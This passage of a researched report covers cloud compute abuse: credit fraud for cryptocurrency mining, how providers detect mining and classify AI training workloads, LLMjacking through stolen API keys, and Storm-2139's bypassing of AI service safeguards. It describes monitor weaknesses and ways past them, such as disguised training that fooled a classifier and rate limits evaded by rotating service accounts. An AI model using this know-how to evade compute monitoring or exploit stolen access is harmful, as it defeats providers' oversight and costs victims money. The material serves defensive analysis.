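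Ho's ratio is uncertain because Ether's price moved sharply and he kept most of his coins. But the two results are similar, most likely because both men mined Ether, which suited GPUs, when its price was high. They would still have lost heavily if they had paid for the machines, though a further three- or fourfold rise in Ether's price could have let them break even, at least on paper. The assumption that nobody mines with computing they pay for is therefore safer for Monero on ordinary processors than it was for Ether on GPUs.

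This also helps explain why they went to so much trouble to get credit. A miner on free accounts might earn a few dollars from each one, too little to justify weeks of correspondence with a provider. A few convincing emails that secured a large quota and a deferred bill could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Who approved the credit

Stronger sign-up checks would have helped only a little in both cases, because a basic account can't consume $15,000 of computing a day. The losses grew that large after the providers raised the accounts' limits and agreed to wait for payment. In Parks's case, they did so after he had deceived a provider's employees.

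Every day, cloud companies have to handle requests like the ones these employees received. A real training company with 10,000 students would also need more machines than a new account allows, and might reasonably ask to pay by invoice. A provider that refused would lose the sale. DigitalOcean says in its annual report that most of its revenue has historically come from customers who signed themselves up. A provider that relies on such customers can't investigate each one before doing business with them.

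A provider can investigate the few customers that want hundreds of thousands of dollars in credit. In Ho's case, AWS already dealt with the victim's organisation. Calling someone it knew there, using contact details from before the new account existed, would probably have exposed him. In Parks's case, a provider could have checked whether the business he claimed to run existed. He was also launching machines suited to mining, and tens of thousands of them, even over eight months, were hard to reconcile with teaching 10,000 students. Checking the request against the customer's later use of the machines would have cost very little compared with the eventual loss.

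When the providers grew suspicious, they also relied mainly on what both men said about themselves, though a fraudulent customer has good reason to lie. At this stage, an independent check is more useful than another question, and the provider can limit its losses while it waits for the result. For example, it could freeze the quota at its current level, demand part payment or move the account to prepayment. An honest customer would find this annoying, but could resolve it by paying a bill that was already due.

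Unpaid bills seem to have finally led the providers to act. AWS suspended Ho after its payment requests failed. Parks's provider cited both nonpayment and fraudulent activity, but it isn't clear which it noticed first. It's also unclear when the providers began to worry about the data usage. Their monitoring worked but they responded slowly if they were worried weeks before the bills fell due, whereas if they noticed the usage only when someone reviewed the debt, the monitoring failed too.

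The resemblance between the two cases is also a little weaker than it looks, because part of it is in the prosecutors' wording. CoinGeek quotes the Ho indictment as saying that he won "deferred billing accommodations" and deflected questions about "mounting unpaid subscription balances", and the New York prosecutors later used the same phrases about Parks. They may have borrowed the wording because the conduct was similar, but the shared wording isn't separate evidence that it was. The specific facts, such as Ho's $1.8 million bill and Parks's imaginary students, are better evidence that both men persuaded providers to give them credit.

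### Whether the cases are typical

Ho and Parks are almost certainly unusual in how much they took. One of the largest unpaid bills that Unit 42 found in the PurpleUrchin operation was $190, and what Ho used was worth about 28,000 times as much. A prosecutor is unlikely to pursue someone for $190, especially across borders. Investigating Ho involved the FBI, the Singapore police and officials in both countries, which is hard to justify for a small loss.

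The cases also probably became public only because the providers failed to stop the fraud early. If an employee had rejected the training-company story, or AWS had telephoned Merrill's company in the first week, there would have been no multimillion-dollar loss and probably no prosecution. We therefore can't use these two cases to estimate how often staff approve fraudulent requests. We would need to know how many large requests providers received, how many they refused and how many of the approved ones went unpaid. Providers have those records but don't publish them.

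The method may not have been unusual. Asking for a higher limit and then not paying requires no technical skill, and smaller frauds of the same kind would go unnoticed among a provider's bad debts. An abuse team could check how common it is by looking at what customers ran before defaulting soon after a quota increase. A customer who defaulted on $5,000 after a month of mining is much more like Parks than like a struggling business, even if the finance department treats both debts the same way.

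The cases are also several years old. Providers may have tightened their approvals since 2021, and AWS probably made some changes after the $5 million loss. But there is no public evidence of how well providers now handle such requests.

Ho and Parks were fairly easy to identify once investigators tried. Ho had used an ID that led to his social media accounts, while Parks registered through his own companies and boasted online about the money. Someone who left fewer clues could have taken just as much computing power and appeared in the provider's books only as a customer who didn't pay.

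## Recognising illicit workloads while they run

Charles Parks told a provider that he was building a training company, then launched machines suited to cryptocurrency mining. A provider that monitors how customers use its machines can notice such a mismatch within hours, long before a bill goes unpaid. Monitoring works fairly well for mining because mining programs all behave similarly. AI work is harder to judge because a customer the provider would refuse may run the same software as its best customers.

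### What a provider can see

Some of the evidence is already in the billing records. To charge a customer, the provider must record which types of machine the customer ran, in which regions and for how long, which also shows how quickly usage is growing. The provider can also measure how heavily its processors and GPUs are being used. Network logs record the addresses each machine contacted and how much data it sent, but not what the data contained. Other logs record the domain names each machine looked up.

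Most of these signals are ambiguous. A processor at full load might be mining, rendering a film or simulating the weather. AWS lists sustained high processor or GPU use as a sign of mining only when it doesn't fit the customer's normal operations, and a provider can't know what is normal for someone who joined last week. Some of the alerts in AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* have a similar limitation, because they compare a machine's activity with its past activity. One flags a machine that sends unusually large amounts of data to a particular destination. Such alerts are better suited to catching intruders in established accounts than fraudsters with new ones.

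Memory gives stronger evidence. A provider can inspect the memory of a running virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and divides a physical computer between customers. This involves reading customer data, although no person needs to look at it. Google Cloud says that automated systems process the data and that it analyses only what it needs to detect threats.

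### How Google and AWS recognise mining

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection scans memory in this way. It collects the names of running programs, how much processor time each one uses, readings from the processor's performance counters and hashes of memory pages. (A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, so identical data always gives the same code.) The service compares the hashes with those of known mining programs and also searches for patterns typical of mining, such as fixed numbers that the calculations require. The pattern search can recognise a program that Google has never seen, as long as the program does the same kind of calculation.

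The service scans each machine as soon as it is created and every 30 minutes after that, so it should detect a known mining program within about half an hour if the program runs continuously. Ho Jun Jia was using about $1,200 worth of AWS computing every half hour. To scan this often, Google Cloud stores earlier results and concentrates on smaller, more important sections of memory. The scanner needs no software inside the customer's machine, which makes it hard for an intruder to interfere with.

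The mining scanner concentrates on Linux programs and has limited coverage of Windows. It doesn't support machines with Arm processors or Google's Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory. This encryption keeps a customer's data private, but it also prevents the provider from checking the memory for mining.

Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, relies more on network activity. It checks whether a machine contacts addresses or domain names linked to cryptocurrency, and rates a match as high severity by default. A match doesn't prove that the machine is mining, since a company with a legitimate blockchain business may contact the same addresses. AWS advises such customers to suppress the alert for the machines concerned.

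The domain check covers machines that use Amazon's own servers to look up domain names. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Adds Three New Threat Detections* (2023) announced alerts for machines that start using unfamiliar lookup services instead. Customers can also turn on Runtime Monitoring, which places a small program inside the machine to watch what runs there. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* describes alerts based on operating-system-level behaviour, which a network log can't show.

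AWS says that organisations often discover mining only after they feel the financial effects, and that its recommended measures cut detection time from "days or weeks to minutes". It gives no data for this. Detection within minutes is plausible for a program that contacts a known mining service, but we can infer little from the claim about mining that the lists of known services don't cover.

AWS allows cryptocurrency mining if a customer obtains written approval first. Its staff ask for the business case, the number of machines and emergency contacts. The approval rule makes an alert easier to interpret, because the abuse team can check whether the customer is on a short list of approved miners. A customer who is not on the list has either broken the rules or lost control of a machine.

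### Whom the tools protect

These tools are mainly for customers worried about intruders. According to AWS's *GuardDuty finding types*, GuardDuty produces alerts only in accounts that have enabled it. Google turns its scanner on automatically for organisations with the Premium tier of Security Command Center, its security service, but they can turn it off. Someone who used a stolen card to open an account for mining cryptocurrency has no reason to enable either.

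Providers may run similar checks on every account for their own abuse teams. Google evidently does some of this detection, because it reserves the right to warn customers about mining separately from the alerts in Security Command Center. It isn't clear how much of Google's network this detection covers, or whether it is as thorough as the paid product.

In June 2023, Google announced that it would reimburse customers for up to $1 million in costs from unauthorised mining, as Weiss (2023) reported in Fortune. Under the terms in Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, customers can claim credits for the machines an attacker used, up to $1 million in any 12 months, if Security Command Center fails to detect the attack and notify them. If the notice comes late, the credits cover the costs incurred before it.

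The promise covers only Linux virtual machines and excludes Confidential VMs and several other Google services, including Kubernetes, which runs applications in containers. It also doesn't cover mining by the customer. The customer has to follow Google's security recommendations and file the claim within 30 days of the start of the attack. If mining began on March 2, the deadline would be April 1, and a customer who relied on monthly bills might not yet have looked at the one for March.

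An early warning also counts as notice. If Google alerts a customer that the credentials for one of its accounts have leaked, and the scanner then misses mining that follows, the customer appears to have no claim for the later costs. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* advises customers to monitor their security inbox continuously, because attacks often happen at night, at weekends and on holidays. Google's responsibility ends once it has sent the alert. Even if the scanner detects a miner within 30 minutes, the miner can run from Friday evening to Monday morning if nobody reads the email.

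Still, a company probably wouldn't offer this much money if its scanner often missed ordinary mining on Linux. If Google published the number of claims, outsiders would have good evidence of how often the scanner misses such mining.

### How detectors perform in tests

Academic researchers do publish error rates, though mostly from laboratory tests. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. The detector first checks the pattern of calls across a whole machine. If that looks suspicious, it examines individual programs to find the cryptocurrency miner. The full process takes about 85 seconds.

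One study tested a two-stage deep-learning detector against 123 samples of real mining malware, all from 2021, on a testbed of 50 virtual machines. Depending on the settings, the first stage caught 94% to 97% of the infected machines and wrongly flagged about 1% to 6% of the clean ones. The two stages had average F1 scores of 96% and 92%. F1 combines the share of miners a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

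Processor use is a poor signal by itself because some miners limit it to avoid attention. In a comparison of CryptoGuard with older methods, a detector based on processor use scored 98% when miners used half the processor or more, but only 33% when they used a quarter or less. CryptoGuard scored about 98% throughout. Miners who hold back do earn less, since a program that uses a quarter of a processor earns roughly a quarter as much as one that uses all of it.

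CryptoGuard would probably perform worse in real use than in these tests. For the first stage, the researchers recorded five minutes of activity, trained the detector on the earlier part and tested it on the last 90 seconds, so it was tested on later behaviour from programs it had already seen. The legitimate machines ran only common web servers and databases under artificial load, so the test didn't include video rendering or AI training. CryptoGuard also needs an agent on each monitored machine. A business worried about intruders might install one, but a fraudster in control of the machine could refuse or remove it.

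*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines network traffic instead. Mining programs increasingly encrypt their connections, which hides the content of messages but not their size and timing. Miners and mining services exchange small messages in a regular rhythm, unlike someone browsing the web. The detector scored 0.99 out of 1 on a dataset with roughly equal amounts of mining and normal traffic. Few real networks carry nearly that much mining, so a much larger share of its alarms would probably be false in practice.

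### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 machines, and 100 of them are running illicit workloads. A detector that catches 95% of these will find 95. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 machines, it will raise 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, will be correct.

| Illicit machines caught | Honest machines wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
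|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Cutting false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching the last five illicit machines, which hardly changes it. At the same rate of one illicit machine in 1,000, only about 2% to 8% of the alarms from CryptoGuard's first stage would be correct before the second stage checked them.

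Frequent scans can increase false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest machines in each scan, ran every half hour and made its mistakes at random, it would flag about 38% of honest machines at least once a day. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same unusual but honest machines, so its mistakes would repeatedly affect a smaller group of customers.

Shi and colleagues met the same difficulty on a campus network. They captured six hours of traffic at intervals over a day, containing 28,074 encrypted connections, of which 150 were mining. At its more sensitive setting, their detector found 132 of these (88%), with a false-positive rate of 3.85%. If that rate is the share of non-mining connections it flagged, it raised about 1,075 false alarms, and only about 11% of its alarms were correct. The less sensitive setting found just two fewer mining connections.

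They then added a second check, in which the system contacted each suspicious address, behaved like a mining program and waited to see whether a mining service replied. This removed every false alarm and kept all 132 correct ones. It worked so well because an ordinary web server won't reply like a mining service, even if its traffic happens to have the rhythm of mining. This test used campus traffic, though, and neither group of researchers tried its detector on a live commercial cloud.

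An abuse team can do something similar with information it already has. If it suspended every machine flagged by the detector in the first row of the table, it would shut down more than ten legitimate machines for each illicit one. If it instead looked only at new accounts that had just asked for a much larger quota, and one in 20 of those was illicit, about 83% of the same detector's alarms would be right. The one-in-20 figure is hypothetical, but a provider could work out the real one from its records of past fraud.

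### Why AI work is harder to recognise

A provider can look for cryptocurrency mining because it has recognisable code, needs to contact other miners or a mining service, and is usually against the rules. Illicit AI work has no such signature. Two companies can train the same kind of model with the same free software on the same GPUs, and the provider may be forbidden to serve only one of them. The buyer's identity or purpose makes the work illicit, and neither affects how much power a GPU draws.

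Researchers have therefore asked the narrower question of whether a provider can tell what kind of AI work a customer is doing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that billing data is enough for a rough classification. For example, a bill for 1,000 GPUs over a month shows the most computing the customer can have done, and a bill for two GPUs rules out training a leading model. To classify work more precisely, a provider could define the technical features of large training runs or train a classifier on readings from the machines.

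Classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 workloads on the MIT Supercloud reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model. These results may not carry over to the largest AI workloads on a commercial cloud. Recognising which type of model someone is running also doesn't establish whether they should be allowed to run it.

A few months later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still treated it as an open question whether the data providers already collect could support reliable classification. Any method would have to keep up with changes in chips and software. Customers might also split their work between accounts or providers, so that no single provider saw all of it. Parks's five accounts at one provider suggest that splitting work could be a problem even within a single company.

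### Telling training from inference

The best recent evidence concerns the difference between training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using data, and inference, which runs a finished model to produce answers. The distinction matters because several regulations apply to training above a certain size. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs.

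Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, classified GPU workloads without looking at the model or its data. Once a second, they collected nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, covering training, inference and other work such as mining and graphics. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

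This has a physical cause. To produce an answer, which is called inference, a model makes one pass through its calculations. Training adds a second pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the first. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. A customer can spread this extra computation over time but can't avoid it.

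Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether disguised training could evade detection. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Against kinds of disguise it hadn't seen, the final version averaged 92%, and it detected at least 99.6% of the training spread over several GPUs. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, when the disguise drew on inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Providers therefore have good reason to update their detectors often and keep the details private.

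None of these runs came from real customers. They lasted just under three minutes on average and used at most eight GPUs, while a large training run can occupy thousands for weeks. The paper cites a study of Microsoft Azure machines that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. The signal therefore exists on a live cloud, but the study doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be there. The classifier also needs readings that the customer can't falsify.

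Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms from such a classifier than a provider, which would choose a less sensitive setting to bother fewer legitimate customers. The provider would then miss more training.

Even a classifier that identified every training workload correctly would not show which ones were illicit. Suppose 30,000 of a provider's 100,000 GPU machines are training models, and 100 of those 30,000 are rented by unsanctioned buyers. The classifier would flag all 30,000, but ordinary customers would be using 99.7% of them. This would narrow the search from 100,000 machines to 30,000, but the provider would still need another way to find the 100.

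An unsanctioned buyer may be running a finished model rather than training one. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this can use as much computing power as a small training run, for example when the model reasons at length or tries a problem many times. The rules it discusses mostly measure training, so they would miss this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that current methods can tell the two kinds of work apart, but warns that this depends on their patterns remaining distinct. If systems increasingly learn while they are in use, a provider would have trouble deciding whether a workload counts as training, let alone detecting it.

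The most practical use of these classifiers may be to check what customers say about their workloads. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could ask customers to declare their workloads and compare the declarations with what the machines do. If a customer claimed to render films but spent three weeks training a large model, the abuse team would have a specific discrepancy to ask about. But this check catches only customers who lie about their work. Someone using a false identity could truthfully declare that they were training an AI model, and the provider's measurements would match the declaration.

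## Hijacked customer accounts

Someone who hijacks an existing account doesn't need a false identity or a cover story. The provider verified the customer long ago, the customer pays its bills, and the quota may already allow hundreds of machines. The provider's checks on the customer's identity, payment and credit were correct, but they don't show that somebody else now has the password.

### Why the provider sees less

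This is why Microsoft considers mining harder to spot in a hijacked account than in a free trial. Nearly all the hijacked accounts that Microsoft's incident team described in 2023 lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The team found no sign that intruders had guessed passwords, so it suspects most used leaked ones.

An intruder who signs in with a stolen password can still look different from an employee. Many intruders connected through proxy services or from unusual places, and Microsoft's system for rating sign-ins gave them high risk scores. A high score blocks a sign-in only if the customer has set a policy to do so.

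An established account also has a history that the provider can compare with new activity. In one case, users who had never created a machine created GPU machines, in an organisation that had never used GPUs and in regions that were unusual for it. The whole deployment took three hours. This is very unusual activity, but a company starting its first AI project also rents GPUs for the first time, perhaps in a new region because its usual one has none available. The provider has to ask the customer to find out which explanation is right.

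Quotas still help a little. An intruder who requests a higher quota risks a review, and some intruders can't request one at all, so they use up the account's existing quota. A large unused quota therefore mostly benefits intruders, and Microsoft advises customers to limit it.

### Mining in 2021 and now

Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021), the usual source for statistics on what intruders do, found that 43 (86%) of 50 recently compromised virtual machines on Google Cloud were mining cryptocurrency. Intruders used 10% to look for other vulnerable systems and 8% to attack other targets, with some machines used for more than one purpose. ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021) reports that in 58% of cases, intruders installed the miner within 22 seconds of getting in, which suggests they used a script and is too fast for any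 abuse team to respond.

Fifty machines is a small sample, and Google's summary doesn't explain how it chose them. Even if they were chosen at random, mining's true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. Like the other published cases, the sample also leaves out undetected break-ins, which probably inflates the figure. Breaking into one machine also differs from hijacking an account, because an intruder on a single machine may get only that machine's processor, while one with powerful account credentials can start as many machines as the quota allows.

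Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and shows a change in how intruders get in. The 2021 column below comes from Neowin's *Google Cloud instances are being hacked to mine crypto*.

| Way in | 2021 sample | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 48% | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Flaws in third-party software | 26% | 2.9% | 44.5% |

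Google suggests that its stricter default settings may have blocked easier ways in. That may be part of the explanation, but the share for software flaws has varied so much that one half-year is weak evidence of a trend. The share could depend heavily on which flaws are new. Intruders were using a serious flaw in React Server Components, a popular web framework, to install miners within about 48 hours of its disclosure.

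It's less clear whether mining by intruders has declined. The same report includes figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose investigators found that intruders went after data in 73% of cloud-related incidents and got in through identity problems, such as stolen credentials, in 83%. Comparing the 73% with the 86% from 2021 doesn't show that data theft has replaced mining, because the 2021 figure covers only machines on Google Cloud, while Mandiant's figures come from its client work on several companies' clouds and online software. A company is also more likely to call in investigators over stolen customer records than over a mining bill.

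Attackers still use hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a group that used customers' valid credentials to mine on two AWS services from November 2, 2025. Miners were running within ten minutes of the group's first access. The group created more than 50 clusters of containers in some attacks, along with groups of virtual machines that could each grow to 999 machines. It also changed a setting on the virtual machines so that victims had to take an extra step before deleting them.

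AWS's engineers discovered the campaign when they noticed similar techniques in several customers' accounts. One advantage a provider has over its customers is that it can see the same strange event happening to many of them at once. Microsoft likewise found one intruder using the same deployment pattern in several hijacked subscriptions.

AWS may have detected the campaign within a day of its start. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first detection to November 2, the day AWS says the campaign began. However, that start date may only be the earliest activity AWS found, and the group's mining image had been on Docker Hub since October 29. AWS still described the campaign as ongoing in its December account, so detection hadn't stopped the group. AWS treats the misuse of valid credentials as the customer's side of a shared responsibility.

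AWS doesn't give the number of victims or the cost. Docker Hub recorded more than 100,000 downloads of the image, but one victim could account for hundreds. For example, an account with 50 clusters, each running ten copies, might produce 500 downloads, so 200 such accounts would produce 100,000.

### The Missouri bill

*Two Iranian Nationals Indicted in Local Cryptojacking Case* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri, 2021) accuses Danial Jeloudar and Saeeid Safaei of getting into the cloud account of a technology company in St. Charles, Missouri, and setting up at least five servers to mine cryptocurrency. The company discovered the fraud when it received a bill for more than $760,000.

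Prosecutors haven't named the provider or said when the intrusion began. Divided among five servers, the bill would be about $152,000 each, so the servers must have been very expensive or run for a long time, or there must have been many more than five. In any of these cases, the charges would probably have stood out in the account's cost records before the bill arrived. These are only allegations, and both men were believed to be living abroad.

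### Stolen access to AI models

Intruders can now exploit hijacked accounts without running any machines, by using the large language models that cloud providers host. A customer's software sends requests to these models with an API key, a code that identifies the account, and the provider charges by the token, a short piece of text. Anyone with the key, or with cloud credentials that give access to the models, can also send requests. There is no mining program for a memory scan to find and no connection to a mining service. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains that the provider treats the requests as ordinary use and bills the customer.

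Sysdig first described the use of stolen cloud credentials to access AI models in May 2024 and called it LLMjacking. Its researchers saw intruders steal credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, and then try to reach Anthropic's Claude models. The intruders' script could test credentials for ten AI services, including AWS, Azure and OpenAI, without running any real queries, so the tests added little or nothing to the bill.

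Sysdig calculated that a victim could lose $46,080 a day. This assumes that the intruder uses the full allowance of 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average of $0.016 per thousand, around the clock in four regions:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

That is a worst case, not a bill that anyone received. The calculation uses the initial quota, so it applies even if the victim never asked for a higher one. An account with a GPU quota of zero could still start with an allowance of AI output worth thousands of dollars a day.

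Customers had to request access to a model before using it. Sysdig considered this more of a "speed bump" than a security measure, because providers approved some requests automatically and required only a short form for others. The check also fails if an intruder can fill in the form from inside the account. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* summarises a case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which this seems to have happened. The intruder couldn't use the models at first, but gained wider permissions, completed the access requirements and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a rate limit slowed the traffic.

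Early users of stolen access weren't especially malicious. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig examined for *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* were role-play. Sysdig also estimated that newer models could cost victims two to three times as much as it first calculated, which would put the worst case at roughly $92,000 to $138,000 a day.

Actual losses have since reached that range. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, draws on several incidents that Mandiant handled in 2026. In some cases, charges exceeded $100,000 in one day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before the intruders lost access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that bills can reach $100,000 in minutes, but the passages it quotes from Google don't support that.

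The largest case involved Jet Night, a service that sells access to AI models for about $60 a month. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. If those calls account for the whole bill, each cost about $2. That is a lot for one request, so the total may include other use. At Sysdig's original worst-case rate, losing that much would have taken about three weeks.

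Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking, the use of hijacked accounts to run AI models, over cryptocurrency mining. That is plausible because, on Sysdig's figures, a miner earns about two cents for each dollar of stolen computing, whereas AI output has value to whoever requested it and the intruder can resell the access. Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group told journalists that his team saw only a few cases at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole criminal market. However, nobody has published a count of victims, and some of the increase may come from investigators knowing what to look for.

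### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. It named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft alleges that members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services including its own Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what those services would produce. It says they then sold access to others, who made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

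The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members began blaming each other, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a proxy service had more than 3,500 users and that the operation might have stolen "millions" from Azure. The sender apparently wanted to incriminate rivals, so these numbers are weak evidence. Microsoft doesn't say how much was lost, how many customers were affected, or what first alerted it.

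Microsoft would have had a reason to pursue this group even if every customer had paid the bill. The images broke its rules and the group had bypassed its safeguards, which put the company's reputation at risk. It would have had much less reason to investigate an intruder who used the same stolen keys to write ordinary software.

### Who noticed, and when

| Case | Start | Discovery | Discovered by | Cost |
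|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri company | Not public | When the bill arrived | Customer | More than $760,000 |
| First LLMjacking case | Not public | By May 2024 | Sysdig | Not public; calculated maximum of $46,080 a day |
| Storm-2139 | Not public | By December 2024 | Microsoft | Not public |
| AWS mining campaign | November 2, 2025, or slightly earlier | November 2, 2025 | AWS | Not public |
| CrowdStrike's case | May 2026 | Not public; rate limit took effect after two minutes | Not public | Not public |
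| Jet Night's supplier | 2026 | Not public | Probably the victim | Nearly $1 million |

Only the AWS campaign has dates for both its start and its discovery. In the Jet Night case, the service announced several outages, probably when customers revoked stolen keys, and Google infers from these outages that victims noticed.

Google Cloud estimates that discovering a break-in takes "days to months" if an organisation has no central logs and relies on the project's owner to report trouble, but is almost immediate with strong monitoring. In one incident on a test machine within Google's parent company, Alphabet, the standard abuse system raised a mining alert, and staff investigated and contained the break-in within an hour. Those staff already had permission to examine the machine, whereas an outside customer may first have to find the right person.

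Intruders who cause no spike in spending can stay far longer. Mandiant's cases from the second half of 2025 include two spy groups that stole data without causing an unusual bill. One kept its access to a victim's systems for over two years, and the other remained undetected for at least 18 months.

### Disabling leaked keys

Programmers sometimes accidentally publish a key along with their code. When Google Cloud detects an exposed service account key, which software uses to log in, it disables the key by default, even if the customer hasn't noticed the leak. But any of the customer's software that still relies on the key will stop working.

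Criminals search the same public places. Google's researchers found one group collecting keys from public code on GitHub and testing them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Storm-2139 also got its credentials from public sources. These cases show that some published keys keep working long enough for someone to steal and use them. They don't show how often automatic disabling succeeds, because they don't include keys that were disabled before anyone could misuse them.

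Many stolen credentials never appear in public. Intruders take them from laptops, private databases or active login sessions, which searches of public code don't cover. Stolen credentials can also work for years. In late 2025, an intruder got into one company with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022. Keys that expired after a few hours would have prevented this, and Dan Moore of the identity-software company FusionAuth recommends them in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*.

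Disabling the original key may also come too late. The group in the AWS campaign created a new user with its own access key, and one intruder in Google's report tried to generate more API keys. Responders therefore have to deal with everything the intruder created, which takes longer than disabling one key.

### Spending alerts and caps

A spending alert would have helped the Missouri company if the servers ran for weeks. But the customer usually has to set up the alert, as Allan Juma of the security company ESET points out in ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*. Alerts also lag behind usage, sometimes by a day or more, so an intruder running up charges of $100,000 a day could cost the victim that much before the first warning.

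Choosing the threshold for a spending alert is also difficult. Suppose a company normally spends $100,000 a month and sets an alert at $150,000. An intruder who uses $1,000 a day adds about $30,000 a month and never triggers it. Lowering the threshold to $110,000 would catch the intruder, but ordinary projects would also trigger the alert so often that staff might start ignoring it. Crystal Morin of Sysdig similarly says in IT Brew that an intruder's modest use may go unnoticed, while use of two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike.

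A spending cap stops the spending, while an alert only reports it, and Google recommends using both. But a cap can also cut off the customer's own service on a busy day, so a business that depends on AI may set it high or not at all. Rate limits are less disruptive and act faster, as CrowdStrike's case showed, but they have to apply to the whole account. In another case in Google's report, the intruder evaded the limits by repeatedly replacing the service accounts that sent the requests. Customers have a strong reason to set caps and rate limits carefully, because Google's reimbursement promise covers undetected mining but not stolen AI calls.

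An intruder with many victims may stay under even a sensible cap on each account. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a proxy that drew on 55 stolen keys for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could spread requests among them. If $10,000 of daily use were divided equally among 55 accounts, each would be charged about $182 a day. A large company might not notice that charge, but a provider that compared the accounts could find the same proxy behind all of them.

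## Resold access and hidden final users

When an intruder hijacks an account, the provider can ask the real customer about the activity. Asking a reseller is less useful, because a reseller expects strangers to use its account, may not know what they are doing, and may earn more by not asking them.

### What a provider knows about a reseller's customers

People buy through resellers for ordinary reasons. A local reseller might offer support in their language, accept a payment method the provider doesn't, or put several providers' products on one bill. For AI, services called relays let developers use many companies' models through a single API, the connection one program uses to send requests to another.

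*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relay works. A developer sends a request to the relay, which decrypts it, chooses where to forward it and passes back the answer. The provider sees only the relay's account and network address, and the developer can't see which model the relay used.

Renting machines through a reseller hides the final user in much the same way, and the reseller's tenants can change daily without anyone telling the provider. The provider could ask for the tenants' names, but a reseller may hesitate to give its customer list to a company that could sell to those customers directly.

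Providers therefore depend on resellers to check their own customers, which makes it important to check the resellers. Microsoft rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to become partners between April 2024 and April 2025. This number doesn't show how well Microsoft stopped fraud, because Microsoft gives neither the total number of applications nor the number of fraudulent applicants it accepted. One person may also have applied many times, and not every Microsoft partner resells cloud services.

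### RedVDS

Some resellers set out to serve criminals. RedVDS rented out Windows machines for as little as $24 a month and had advertised them on its own website since 2019. It owned no data centres and, according to Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026), rented servers from at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. It took payment in cryptocurrency and said in its terms of service that it kept no activity logs, so even a host that demanded answers from RedVDS might have learned little about its customers.

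Those customers used the machines mostly for phishing and payment fraud. Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime* reports more than $66 million in confirmed losses since 2019. H2-Pharma, a drug company in Alabama, lost over $7.3 million after criminals who were reading its email posed as a supplier and gave it new bank details. The hosts didn't bear these losses, and Microsoft doesn't accuse RedVDS of cheating them, so unpaid bills probably didn't expose the service.

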